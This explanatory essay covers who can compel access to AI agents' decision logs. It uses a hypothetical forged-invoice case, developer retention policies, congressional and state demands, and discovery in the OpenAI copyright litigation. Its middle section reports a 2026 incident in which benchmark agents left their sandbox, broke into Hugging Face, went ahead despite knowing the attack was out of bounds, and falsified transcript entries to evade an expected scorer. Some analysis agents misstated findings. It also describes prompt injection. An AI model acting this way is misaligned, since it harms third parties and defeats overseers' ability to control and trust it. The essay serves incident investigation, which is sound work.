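# Who can compel access to an AI system's decision logs after an incident

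## What an AI agent's logs contain and who holds them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. The software that runs it can store what the agent received, produced and did, and the stored record of one run is its decision log. After an accident or a fraud, that log is often the best evidence of what went wrong. The companies that built or ran the agent usually hold the log. Whether an injured customer, the police or a regulator can force them to hand it over depends on several bodies of law, most of them older than AI agents, including the rules for civil lawsuits, criminal procedure, product safety and accident investigation.

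A hypothetical case shows which records someone could request after an incident. A furniture manufacturer uses an AI purchasing agent to pay its suppliers. It rents the agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's language model and connected it to the payment interface of the manufacturer's bank. A clerk tells the agent to pay the invoices that are due. One is a forged invoice for €200,000, with a real supplier's name, a new account number, and a link to a forged web page that confirms the change of account. The agent opens the page, finds that the details match, and instructs the bank to pay. Six weeks later, the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

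The manufacturer is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use in its own work. The company that trained the model is the developer. The bank is a tool provider, a separate company whose service the agent uses and which keeps its own records of that use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts firms that build the software around a model among a system's developers, and uses "deployer" for whoever operates the system and serves it to users. The software firm is both under the paper's definitions, so it is less confusing to call it the "software firm".

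| Entry in the decision log | In the purchasing agent's run | Who may hold a copy |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as "pay known suppliers only" | Software firm, developer |
| User request | The clerk's instruction to pay what is due | Manufacturer, software firm, developer |
| Material the agent read | The invoice and the forged web page | Manufacturer (the invoice), software firm, developer |
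| Chain of thought | The text in which the model reasons that the new account is genuine | Developer; the software firm may have a summary or an encrypted copy |
| Checks by the surrounding software | A filter that looks up the supplier's name | Software firm |
| Tool call | The order to pay €200,000, with the time | Software firm, developer, bank |
| Result | The bank's confirmation and reference number | Bank, software firm, developer |

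In this record, the activity log lists prompts, outputs, tool calls and results, with times. The developer appears in every row but one because the model typically runs on servers the developer owns or rents, and at each step the software firm's program sends the model its instructions, the request and whatever the agent has read so far. The bank sees far less because it is only a tool provider. Chan and colleagues write that an agent's operator generally has access to all its outputs, while a tool provider knows only those that concern its own service. The bank could prove that a valid payment order arrived at 10:42 on Monday, but it would have no record of the forged page.

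Technical choices made without lawsuits in mind can also affect where parts of the record end up. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers an API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. According to its documentation page *API and data retention*, when Claude operates a computer through the API, the screenshots and files stay in the customer's environment. With OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, data that an agent sends to an outside tool server is subject to that server's retention policy.

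*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain when an attacker has compromised an agent. It calls for more than the table lists: every read and write to the agent's memory, the tools the agent could have used as well as those it did use, and the identity behind each action. Memory records matter because the tampering may happen well before the payment. If the forger had added the new account number to the agent's stored supplier list a month earlier, Monday's log would show the agent correctly paying a supplier already on its list. Identity records help assign blame because they show whether the agent paid with the clerk's credentials or its own.

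### Why a log alone may not show the cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from the way aviation and other dangerous industries study accidents, and treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. Some causes lie in how companies trained and built the system, some in the circumstances of the run, and some in what the authors call cognitive errors, meaning visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. (They don't assume that an agent has a humanlike mind.)

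All of these could apply to the €200,000. The forged page may have contained a planted instruction (known as prompt injection), invisible to human readers, telling any AI system to treat the account as verified. The software firm may have left out a check that compares new account numbers with old ones. Or the agent may have had the old number in its input and overlooked the difference. These explanations can all be true, and each points to a different defendant in a lawsuit.

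To tell them apart, Ezell and colleagues argue, investigators need three kinds of information:

- Activity logs. The authors include the chain of thought here, and they rate it among the few items that help with every sort of cause. The user's prompt helps only with the circumstances.
- System documentation and access. This covers the exact model version and settings, descriptions of how the developer trained the model, and change logs that show what a recent update altered. In severe cases it extends to the model itself, either on the developer's premises or through a special interface.
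- Tool information. Investigators want to know what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, what errors came back, and what state the tool was in before and after. In the invented case they would ask whether the bank's interface returned a warning that name and account did not match, and whether the software firm's program passed that warning on to the model.

The EchoLeak case shows how little outsiders can determine without an agent's logs. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories describe what happened. Ezell and colleagues tried to diagnose the flaw from those advisories, but could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request or had recognised them and complied anyway.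 They concluded that answering this would require the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning, and the change logs for Microsoft's defences.

Documentation and access matter because a log shows the order of events, which is weak evidence of cause. The agent read the forged page and then paid, but it might have paid even if it hadn't read the page. Investigators can test this by running the task again with the hidden line removed. Ezell and colleagues specify that a rerun may need the same model version and runtime environment as the incident. If the developer has since replaced the model, a rerun on its successor tests a different system.

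Even with the right version, an outsider has limited control. Language models pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, its recent models reject any request that changes temperature from its default, so an investigator using the public interface can't reduce the randomness. A sensible test is to repeat the payment task many times, with and without the hidden line, and compare how often the money goes out. Anthropic also checks that reasoning a customer sends back to these models still follows an unaltered conversation, and a request can fail if someone has edited an earlier message. An investigator would therefore probably need the developer's cooperation to replay Monday's run with one line removed and everything after it unchanged.

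A model's chain of thought sometimes shows why it acted. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. They add that such text does not always match the process that produced the action. It is good evidence, but an investigator would want to check it against a rerun.

### Why records go missing before anyone asks

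A log contains only what somebody chose to record. A practice essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a tutorial for lawyers and records managers, lists choices that engineers make long before any dispute. They may log a tool call without its contents, keep one request in a hundred, or record that "the service" answered without recording which model version did. Each is a reasonable way to save money. If the software firm had not recorded the model version, nobody could be sure afterwards which model to rerun.

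Outside material can also disappear. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that manipulated input may exist only briefly, before or during the run, and a forger has good reason to take down a forged web page once the money arrives. They also warn that a compromised agent may alter its own logs.

Then there is plain deletion. In early December 2026 the large developers' terms for business customers differed a good deal:

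- OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Its main interface also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, and data from its agents interface stays until someone deletes it.
- Anthropic has two descriptions. In Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, a help page, the company undertakes to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but it can keep flagged content for up to two years and the scores its misuse classifiers assign for up to seven. In its developer documentation, Anthropic tells customers that it doesn't retain prompts and outputs by default at all, except with its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, where it requires 30 days. Transcripts from agents that Anthropic hosts remain until the customer deletes them.
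- Google keeps prompts, context and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. On its cloud platform for larger businesses, Google may log prompts to most of its own models only when a classifier flags them, and then for up to 90 days. Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default.

The manufacturer discovered its loss after about 42 days. By then, a 30-day log would be gone and a 55-day log would have 13 days left. The longer retention periods for flagged content would be unlikely to help, because a supplier payment probably looks too ordinary for a misuse classifier to flag. The software firm and the manufacturer might still have copies, depending on how long each chose to keep them. Google's *Data logging and sharing*, for example, describes separate logs that belong to the customer. They are on by default for newer projects, and the project's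 owner can switch them off at any time.

Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer agrees not to store prompts and responses after returning an answer. These contracts appeal to firms with confidential data, but OpenAI grants them only to customers it approves, and features outside the contract may still store data. Since June 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, even zero-retention customers must accept 30 days of storage if they want to use the company's most capable models, because some attacks only become visible across many requests. If a customer buys such a model through Amazon's cloud, the stored data stays with Amazon, so an investigator has a fifth company to approach.

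An investigator may be unable to read an agent's chain of thought even when every company has kept its files. Anthropic doesn't return a model's raw reasoning under any setting. Customers get a summary written by a different model or, on most recent models, an empty field unless they ask for the summary. OpenAI doesn't return reasoning text through its API either. Both companies do send customers an encrypted copy, which the customer's software passes back so that the model can continue from where it left off. Under a zero-retention contract, the only surviving record of why the agent paid could be this ciphertext on the software firm's servers. The firm can't read it, and the developer presumably could but no longer has a copy, so an investigator would need the ciphertext from the firm and help decrypting it from the developer.

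The law limits routine deletion through a preservation duty, which forbids deleting evidence once a lawsuit or investigation is expected or ordered. The developers' terms allow longer storage where the law requires it. But for six weeks nobody at the manufacturer knew there was anything to preserve. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage from the start for agents in riskier settings, such as one that can make purchases with a user's accounts. Companies currently decide for themselves whether to do this, since the EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027.

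### Powers to compel, and five questions about each

The law provides several ways to obtain the records that survive. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit when each side can obtain relevant evidence from the other and from outsiders. A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce. A warrant is a judge's permission for the police to search for evidence and seize it. Inspection is a regulator's power to examine a company's documents, premises or systems for itself. A duty to report obliges a company to tell an authority about an incident without being asked.

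Five questions bring out how these differ in practice:

1. Who may ask? The manufacturer can sue and use discovery, but only the authorities can apply for a warrant.
2. What triggers the power? It may take a filed lawsuit, a suspected crime or a harm of a certain kind, and a rule written for deaths and injuries may not cover a stolen €200,000.
3. Whom does it reach? A demand that binds the software firm may do nothing to the developer, which could be in another country.
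4. What happens on refusal? A court can fine a company that defies its order. A company that turns down a polite request risks little more than its reputation.
5. Who then sees the material? A protective order, by which a court limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it, could let the manufacturer's lawyers read the chain of thought and keep it from everyone else who uses the same agent.

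## Access by consent after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Companies sometimes hand over their logs just because someone asked. An incident in July 2026 showed how much access an outsider can get by asking, and how much that access depends on who asks.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of test software through one particular flaw. Some left their test environment, found a way to exchange messages, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials, but the company did not know whose system it was.

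According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised on July 20 that it and Hugging Face were looking at the same intrusion. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials while investigating a problem of their own, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. They made the connection only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI told the public the next day.

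### What Hugging Face could work out alone

Hugging Face first rebuilt about 17,600 actions from its own records and from logs the agents had left on an outside sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep programs isolated. Most of those actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

Hugging Face used AI to read the logs in hours, where it would normally have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Anyone else who obtains a hacking agent's logs could run into the same filters.

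Hugging Face's own records showed what the agents did to it, but did not identify the model or its operator. If OpenAI had not made the connection, Hugging Face would probably have needed the police or a court to find out whose logs to ask for.

The records were also weak evidence of motive. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", noting that it had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. That is a sensible inference from conduct, but the investigators who later read the agents' reasoning could say more. Early accounts said the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. The reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted clues about how the automated scorer worked, because many had concluded that their tasks were impossible. Some may have been, since ExploitGym's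 creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Either motive could have led the agents to the same files on Hugging Face's servers.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

The reasoning came from an inquiry that OpenAI had agreed to. Two investigators were staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, and a third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Their findings appeared on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

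On July 29 the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI chose the period to be covered, June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the investigators read came from its last week. The investigators were to establish which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they worked together and whether they concealed anything. The investigators were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for repair. The scope also excluded the agents' use of message boards during training since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13.

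The visit was planned to last two days. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording the actions and raw chain of thought from one agent's run. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board.

On a second visit, they tested whether this was enough by taking a random sample of messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace three. OpenAI then ran a larger version of the test and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It had selected them by searching for signs of particular intrusion steps, which missed the rest.

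For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI used a simpler search for any run in the period that had accessed the message board. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, alongside more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators repeated their test with 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. They concluded they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

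The test worked because it compared two records. An outsider who receives only the logs a company has selected cannot easily tell what is missing. In the invoice fraud described earlier, the bank's records could serve as the second source, since every payment in them should match a tool call in the software firm's log.

The agents' raw reasoning is useful evidence about the cause of the incident because it makes a simple misunderstanding of the instructions much less likely. OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the intended flaw in the test software, and many of them recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," and went ahead. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

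Other gaps remained. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. The investigators couldn't query it, so they couldn't follow Ezell and colleagues' recommendation to rerun the task with one condition changed. The transcripts also didn't give a time for each action, and OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing capacity to reconstruct them. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Their estimates were usually accurate to within seconds, although one estimate in their checks was about nine hours off.

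OpenAI also had a say in what the investigators published. It could redact anything that wasn't already public, except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public report, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR secured the right to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a notice in the text, and it stated that OpenAI had not.

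### Falsified entries, and too many to read

A log is normally persuasive because a machine made it automatically. US evidence rules let a company authenticate such a record with a certificate that the system producing it is accurate. In this case, however, the agents had interfered with the record. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it evaluated, in which some entries showed a tool call or result that differed from what had happened.

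The agents' reasoning shows that they falsified entries because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. All the false entries that METR identified were small experiments and easy to recognise. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found no sign that any agent had managed to rewrite earlier entries. It warns that skilful falsification would be harder to detect, so the count of 96 is a minimum.

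The investigators needed three visits to find the false entries. An earlier AI-assisted search for deception had missed them, and they came to light only in mid-August, when the investigators followed up the search's results. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would probably have treated the transcripts as accurate.

The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their chain of thought, and a search for attempts to do so found none. In METR's examples, they discuss their experiments openly. Raw reasoning can therefore help an investigator catch false entries in an activity log, which would be harder to spot from prompts, tool calls and results alone. Developers are usually less willing to release this reasoning than any other part of the record.

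OpenAI didn't copy the message board until July 20. By then, agents had gained enough control over some of OpenAI's systems that they could feasibly have deleted messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered much, but couldn't rule it out. In a court case, the other side would ask why nobody had copied the board sooner.

Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would total nearly a billion words, which would take one person about thirty years to read full-time.

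The investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. People read selected passages and checked what they could, but GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It was also one of the two models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on it.

METR reports several problems with the analysis agents' work. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, but failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the episode, it suggested that the third agent might have overstated the concern. METR saw no outright lies, but it isn't confident that it would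 have noticed them.

I don't think this justifies discarding the findings, because METR's central claims rest on several kinds of evidence and the message test gives a decent idea of what is missing. Claims about how often agents did something subtle, such as deceiving people, deserve more caution. Most incidents will also be much smaller. For example, the purchasing agent that paid a forged invoice would leave a log one person could read in an afternoon.

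### A good precedent, or not independent at all

METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts during its own investigation, let staff answer questions, and twice invited the investigators back when they complained of gaps. The extra data revealed the falsified entries, which made the report more embarrassing for OpenAI.

Critics focused on who set the terms of access. In a letter of September 2, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, dismissed the arrangement as supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" (Casar, 2026). He also took many of the letter's facts from their report. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the data to a single week. He asked OpenAI whether the investigators had seen the prompt logs for the whole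 operation and, if not, why not.

METR discloses a conflict of interest. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It acknowledges that these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its conclusions.

Those conclusions seem credible as answers to the seven questions, but the investigators had agreed to study the agents' behaviour, so OpenAI's own decisions were largely off limits. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and the company let its evaluations continue both times. If Hugging Face wanted to prove negligence, it would start with what OpenAI's staff knew and decided each time.

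METR had already described what a fuller inquiry would need. In a proposal summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. OpenAI met some of its requests:

| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
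|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

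METR also suggested experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. A developer is unlikely to volunteer for these experiments because they are expensive and expose the methods it most wants to keep secret.

### What members of Congress received

Members of Congress had no such agreement. On August 10, Casar and 28 other House members asked OpenAI to publish the logs and answer 23 questions by August 24 (Casar, 2026). They wanted the agents' reasoning traces, or at least a detailed description of them.

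OpenAI replied a week late, on August 31. It referred the members to a conference talk, a blog post, the METR report, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar answered two days later that OpenAI had not released the logs. Several questions remained unanswered, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and whether the company had shared information with any government agency. Casar set a new deadline of September 15.

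OpenAI could do this because a letter from a member of Congress has no more legal force than a letter from anyone else. The House and the Senate hold the power to compel evidence and delegate it to their committees. Depending on the committee's rules, the chair may issue a subpoena alone, or may need a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026, so Democrats could request evidence but not compel it. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that House Democrats also wanted AI executives to testify under oath, which only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could bring about.

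Republican subcommittee chairs also wrote letters. Andy Ogles (2026), who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to OpenAI on July 31 and ended by saying he looked forward to working with industry. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who chairs a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, took a harder line in September and opened a formal investigation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he asked 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents, all due on October 1. According to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, the request included internal communications and the reasoning behind decisions by OpenAI's leaders, which METR had not been free to examine. Hawley also complained that the outside investigators had been given too little access.

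A chair's letter in a formal investigation carries somewhat more weight than Casar's because federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly in a committee's investigation or to obstruct it corruptly, for instance by destroying documents. The recipient can still legally decline to answer a voluntary request. OpenAI responded publicly that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

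The October deadline passed without any public sign that OpenAI had supplied the documents or that Hawley had issued a subpoena. On the day of the deadline, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Hawley wanted AI developers to face product-liability standards. At the end of October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) described a request from twenty House Democrats that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and keep a model paused until independent oversight existed.

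### How a committee could force the issue

A subpoena would legally require OpenAI to produce documents, but enforcing it would take time. If a company refuses to comply, the committee can ask the full House or Senate to hold it in contempt and refer the case to federal prosecutors. Contempt of Congress is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison for an individual. But the Justice Department has declined to prosecute some referrals, and a conviction punishes the refusal without forcing the company to hand over the documents.

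A civil suit is more useful for getting the logs, because a judge can order the company to comply and fine it for contempt of court until it does. A federal statute allows the Senate to bring such a suit against a private party, while the House authorises its own suits by resolution. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising website. The Senate voted to go to court the following March, with no votes against, and a judge ordered compliance in August 2016, ten months after the subpoena. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, they could be gone by then, so the early duty to preserve them matters as much as the eventual order.

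A company would also have less control over who sees the material. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, which can include publishing evidence in a committee report. Committees can choose to promise confidentiality. In an earlier request to OpenAI and four other companies, Senator Josh Hawley offered a confidentiality agreement for proprietary material (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

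Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They gain subpoena power on January 3, 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Hawley will lose the chair. Casar and Blumenthal will be in the majority, but each will still need a committee with authority over the subject and the support its rules require for a subpoena. They will also have to compete for time with the wide-ranging investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia that the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, promised in late November.

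If OpenAI refused a Democratic committee's subpoena, a criminal referral would go to President Trump's Justice Department, which might not pursue it. A civil suit would avoid that problem. More likely, the company would negotiate once refusal had real consequences, perhaps by letting committee staff read raw transcripts without keeping copies.

### Who else demanded records

State officials moved faster than Congress. By September, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence and 42 attorneys general had opened a broader investigation, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported that California, OpenAI's home state, had issued a binding subpoena. The public does not yet know what California has obtained.

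U.S. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, urged OpenAI to give cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models, but this was also only a request. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Police and prosecutors could seek a warrant for OpenAI's logs, but no such demand has become public.

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued. It had an obvious injury and, after July 20, a defendant. A lawsuit would have let it seek the records that OpenAI withheld from METR's report. Hugging Face may have had commercial reasons to avoid suing. OpenAI presented the response to the intrusion as a partnership between the two companies, and the Deccan Chronicle reported that by September Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion.

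## Civil discovery of ChatGPT logs in the copyright case against OpenAI

The best public example of plaintiffs gaining access to a developer's logs through a lawsuit is *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a group of cases in the federal court in Manhattan. The New York Times, other publishers and a group of authors accuse OpenAI of copying their work to train its models and of letting ChatGPT reproduce it. They needed ChatGPT's logs to prove the second accusation. Although the cases did not arise from an incident, the dispute over the logs tested many of the rules that someone harmed by an AI agent would have to use.

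Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one party send another a written request for documents or data within its possession, custody or control. The recipient normally has 30 days to respond, and a judge steps in only if the parties disagree. The New York Times sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023, and in May 2024 the news publishers asked for chat logs related to their content. OpenAI replied that it couldn't readily search them. OpenAI (2025) explained in a later brief that it compresses old conversations before moving them into long-term storage, so it would have to decompress billions of them to find every mention of the Times.

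### The order to stop deleting chats

While the parties negotiated, OpenAI kept deleting some conversations, including those that users had asked it to delete. In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, to make OpenAI keep everything. Wang refused, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. Four months later, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without a court order. On May 13, Wang's *Order* (2025) therefore directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

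The presiding district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyrights. If so, the logs left after those deletions would make infringement look rarer than it was.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. The company still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue saving chats from accounts the publishers had flagged. It told customers with zero-retention contracts that the order had never affected them.

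The order also applied only from the day Wang signed it, so it did not cover anything OpenAI had already deleted in the sixteen months since the Times sued.

### From 1.4 billion logs to 20 million

OpenAI had tens of billions of logs, so the parties agreed to work from a sample. According to OpenAI, the publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million and chose the conversations from a list that showed little more than dates.

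According to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded temporary, deleted and enterprise chats. The sample therefore probably did not include the conversations saved by the May order, which had caused most of the public alarm about privacy.

OpenAI spent about two and a half months removing names and other identifiers from the sample. The two sides then found that they disagreed about the next step. OpenAI planned to search the 20 million conversations and hand over the relevant ones, while the publishers wanted them all. On November 7, 2025, Wang sided with the publishers in another *Order*, noting that Anthropic had produced an entire sample of five million records in a similar case brought by music publishers. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had done so voluntarily.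 If so, one company's voluntary production can be used to support an order against another.

Under Rule 26, a party can obtain unprivileged material that is relevant to any party's claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the issues, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit.

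OpenAI argued that almost none of the sample was relevant. The publishers' own expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations related to their works, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI proposed using classifiers, software that sorts conversations by type so that nobody has to read them.

In a ruling dated December 2, 2025, Wang found that the other conversations were relevant too, because of OpenAI's defence. The company claims fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, partly on the ground that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to news articles. The publishers were entitled to check that. The same reasoning could help after an accident. If the maker of a purchasing agent told a court that its product almost never pays forged invoices, the manufacturer that lost €200,000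 could ask for logs of other payments.

### Privacy, burden and the Times's own chats

OpenAI's stronger argument concerned the people in the logs, who had no part in the case and no chance to object. Removing names still leaves medical histories, trading strategies and reporters' notes in the logs, and it may not hide who someone is. In 2006 AOL published searches by 650,000 users without their names, and reporters at the Times identified one of them from her searches.

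OpenAI also relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, an insider-trading case from 2010. A trial judge had ordered the defendants to give the Securities and Exchange Commission thousands of wiretapped conversations. An appeals court found that the judge should first have weighed the privacy of the hundreds of people recorded.

Wang accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere, but thought they were reduced enough by the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifiers, and the protective order.

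Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". An objector must show one or the other to overturn a magistrate judge's discovery decision, which is hard to do. He distinguished the wiretaps because the people on those calls hadn't known they were being recorded, whereas ChatGPT's users had chosen to send their words to OpenAI. He also rejected the argument that Wang should have adopted OpenAI's search proposal as the less intrusive option. Rule 26 requires courts to limit discovery when a party could get the same material in a less burdensome way, but in Stein's view it doesn't require the least burdensome method.

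A commentary in the National Law Review (2026) suggests that when OpenAI offered the sample, it probably assumed it could control what the logs would reveal. OpenAI had also weakened its burden argument by finishing most of the expensive work before the dispute reached Wang.

OpenAI complained of a double standard because its own request for the Times's AI logs had failed. It had sought the prompts that the newspaper's staff entered into ChatExplorer, an internal tool that runs on OpenAI's models, and the tool's answers. The court denied the request on September 19, 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025). The court found the logs irrelevant to the main copyright questions and said that, even if they were relevant, reviewing tens of thousands of entries for privileged material would be disproportionate.

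Tens of thousands of entries were too many for the Times, while 20 million were not too many for OpenAI, mainly because lawyers would have had to read the Times's entries one at a time. Some of those entries might contain legal advice or reveal a journalist's source. OpenAI could process its sample with software. OpenAI's complaint is stronger on privacy, because its users may also have typed in legal advice and confidential sources, and no lawyer reviewed the sample on their behalf.

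### Redactions, more logs and a motion over deleted ones

The publishers still had trouble using the conversations they received. On January 15, Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them quickly and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*).

In March she ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of 78 million and 10 million logs, also with identifiers removed (order quoted in the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these conversations predate a filter that OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. They could therefore show how ChatGPT behaved before the change, which is often what the victim of an incident wants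 to know.

Rule 30(b)(6) requires a company to choose someone to testify on its behalf and to prepare that person to answer. In the March order, Wang also found that OpenAI had not properly prepared its witness, Vincent Monaco, and that OpenAI's objections had frustrated the questioning, so the publishers questioned him again in April.

A motion for sanctions filed on July 9 centred on his second deposition. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search a large set of logs for particular content, although it had been running such searches since before the first lawsuit. They also allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the logs they had picked for the sample, and continued deleting after the May 2025 order. OpenAI had not commented when ABC News published *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) that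 day. It had earlier denied breaking any agreement to produce the whole sample.

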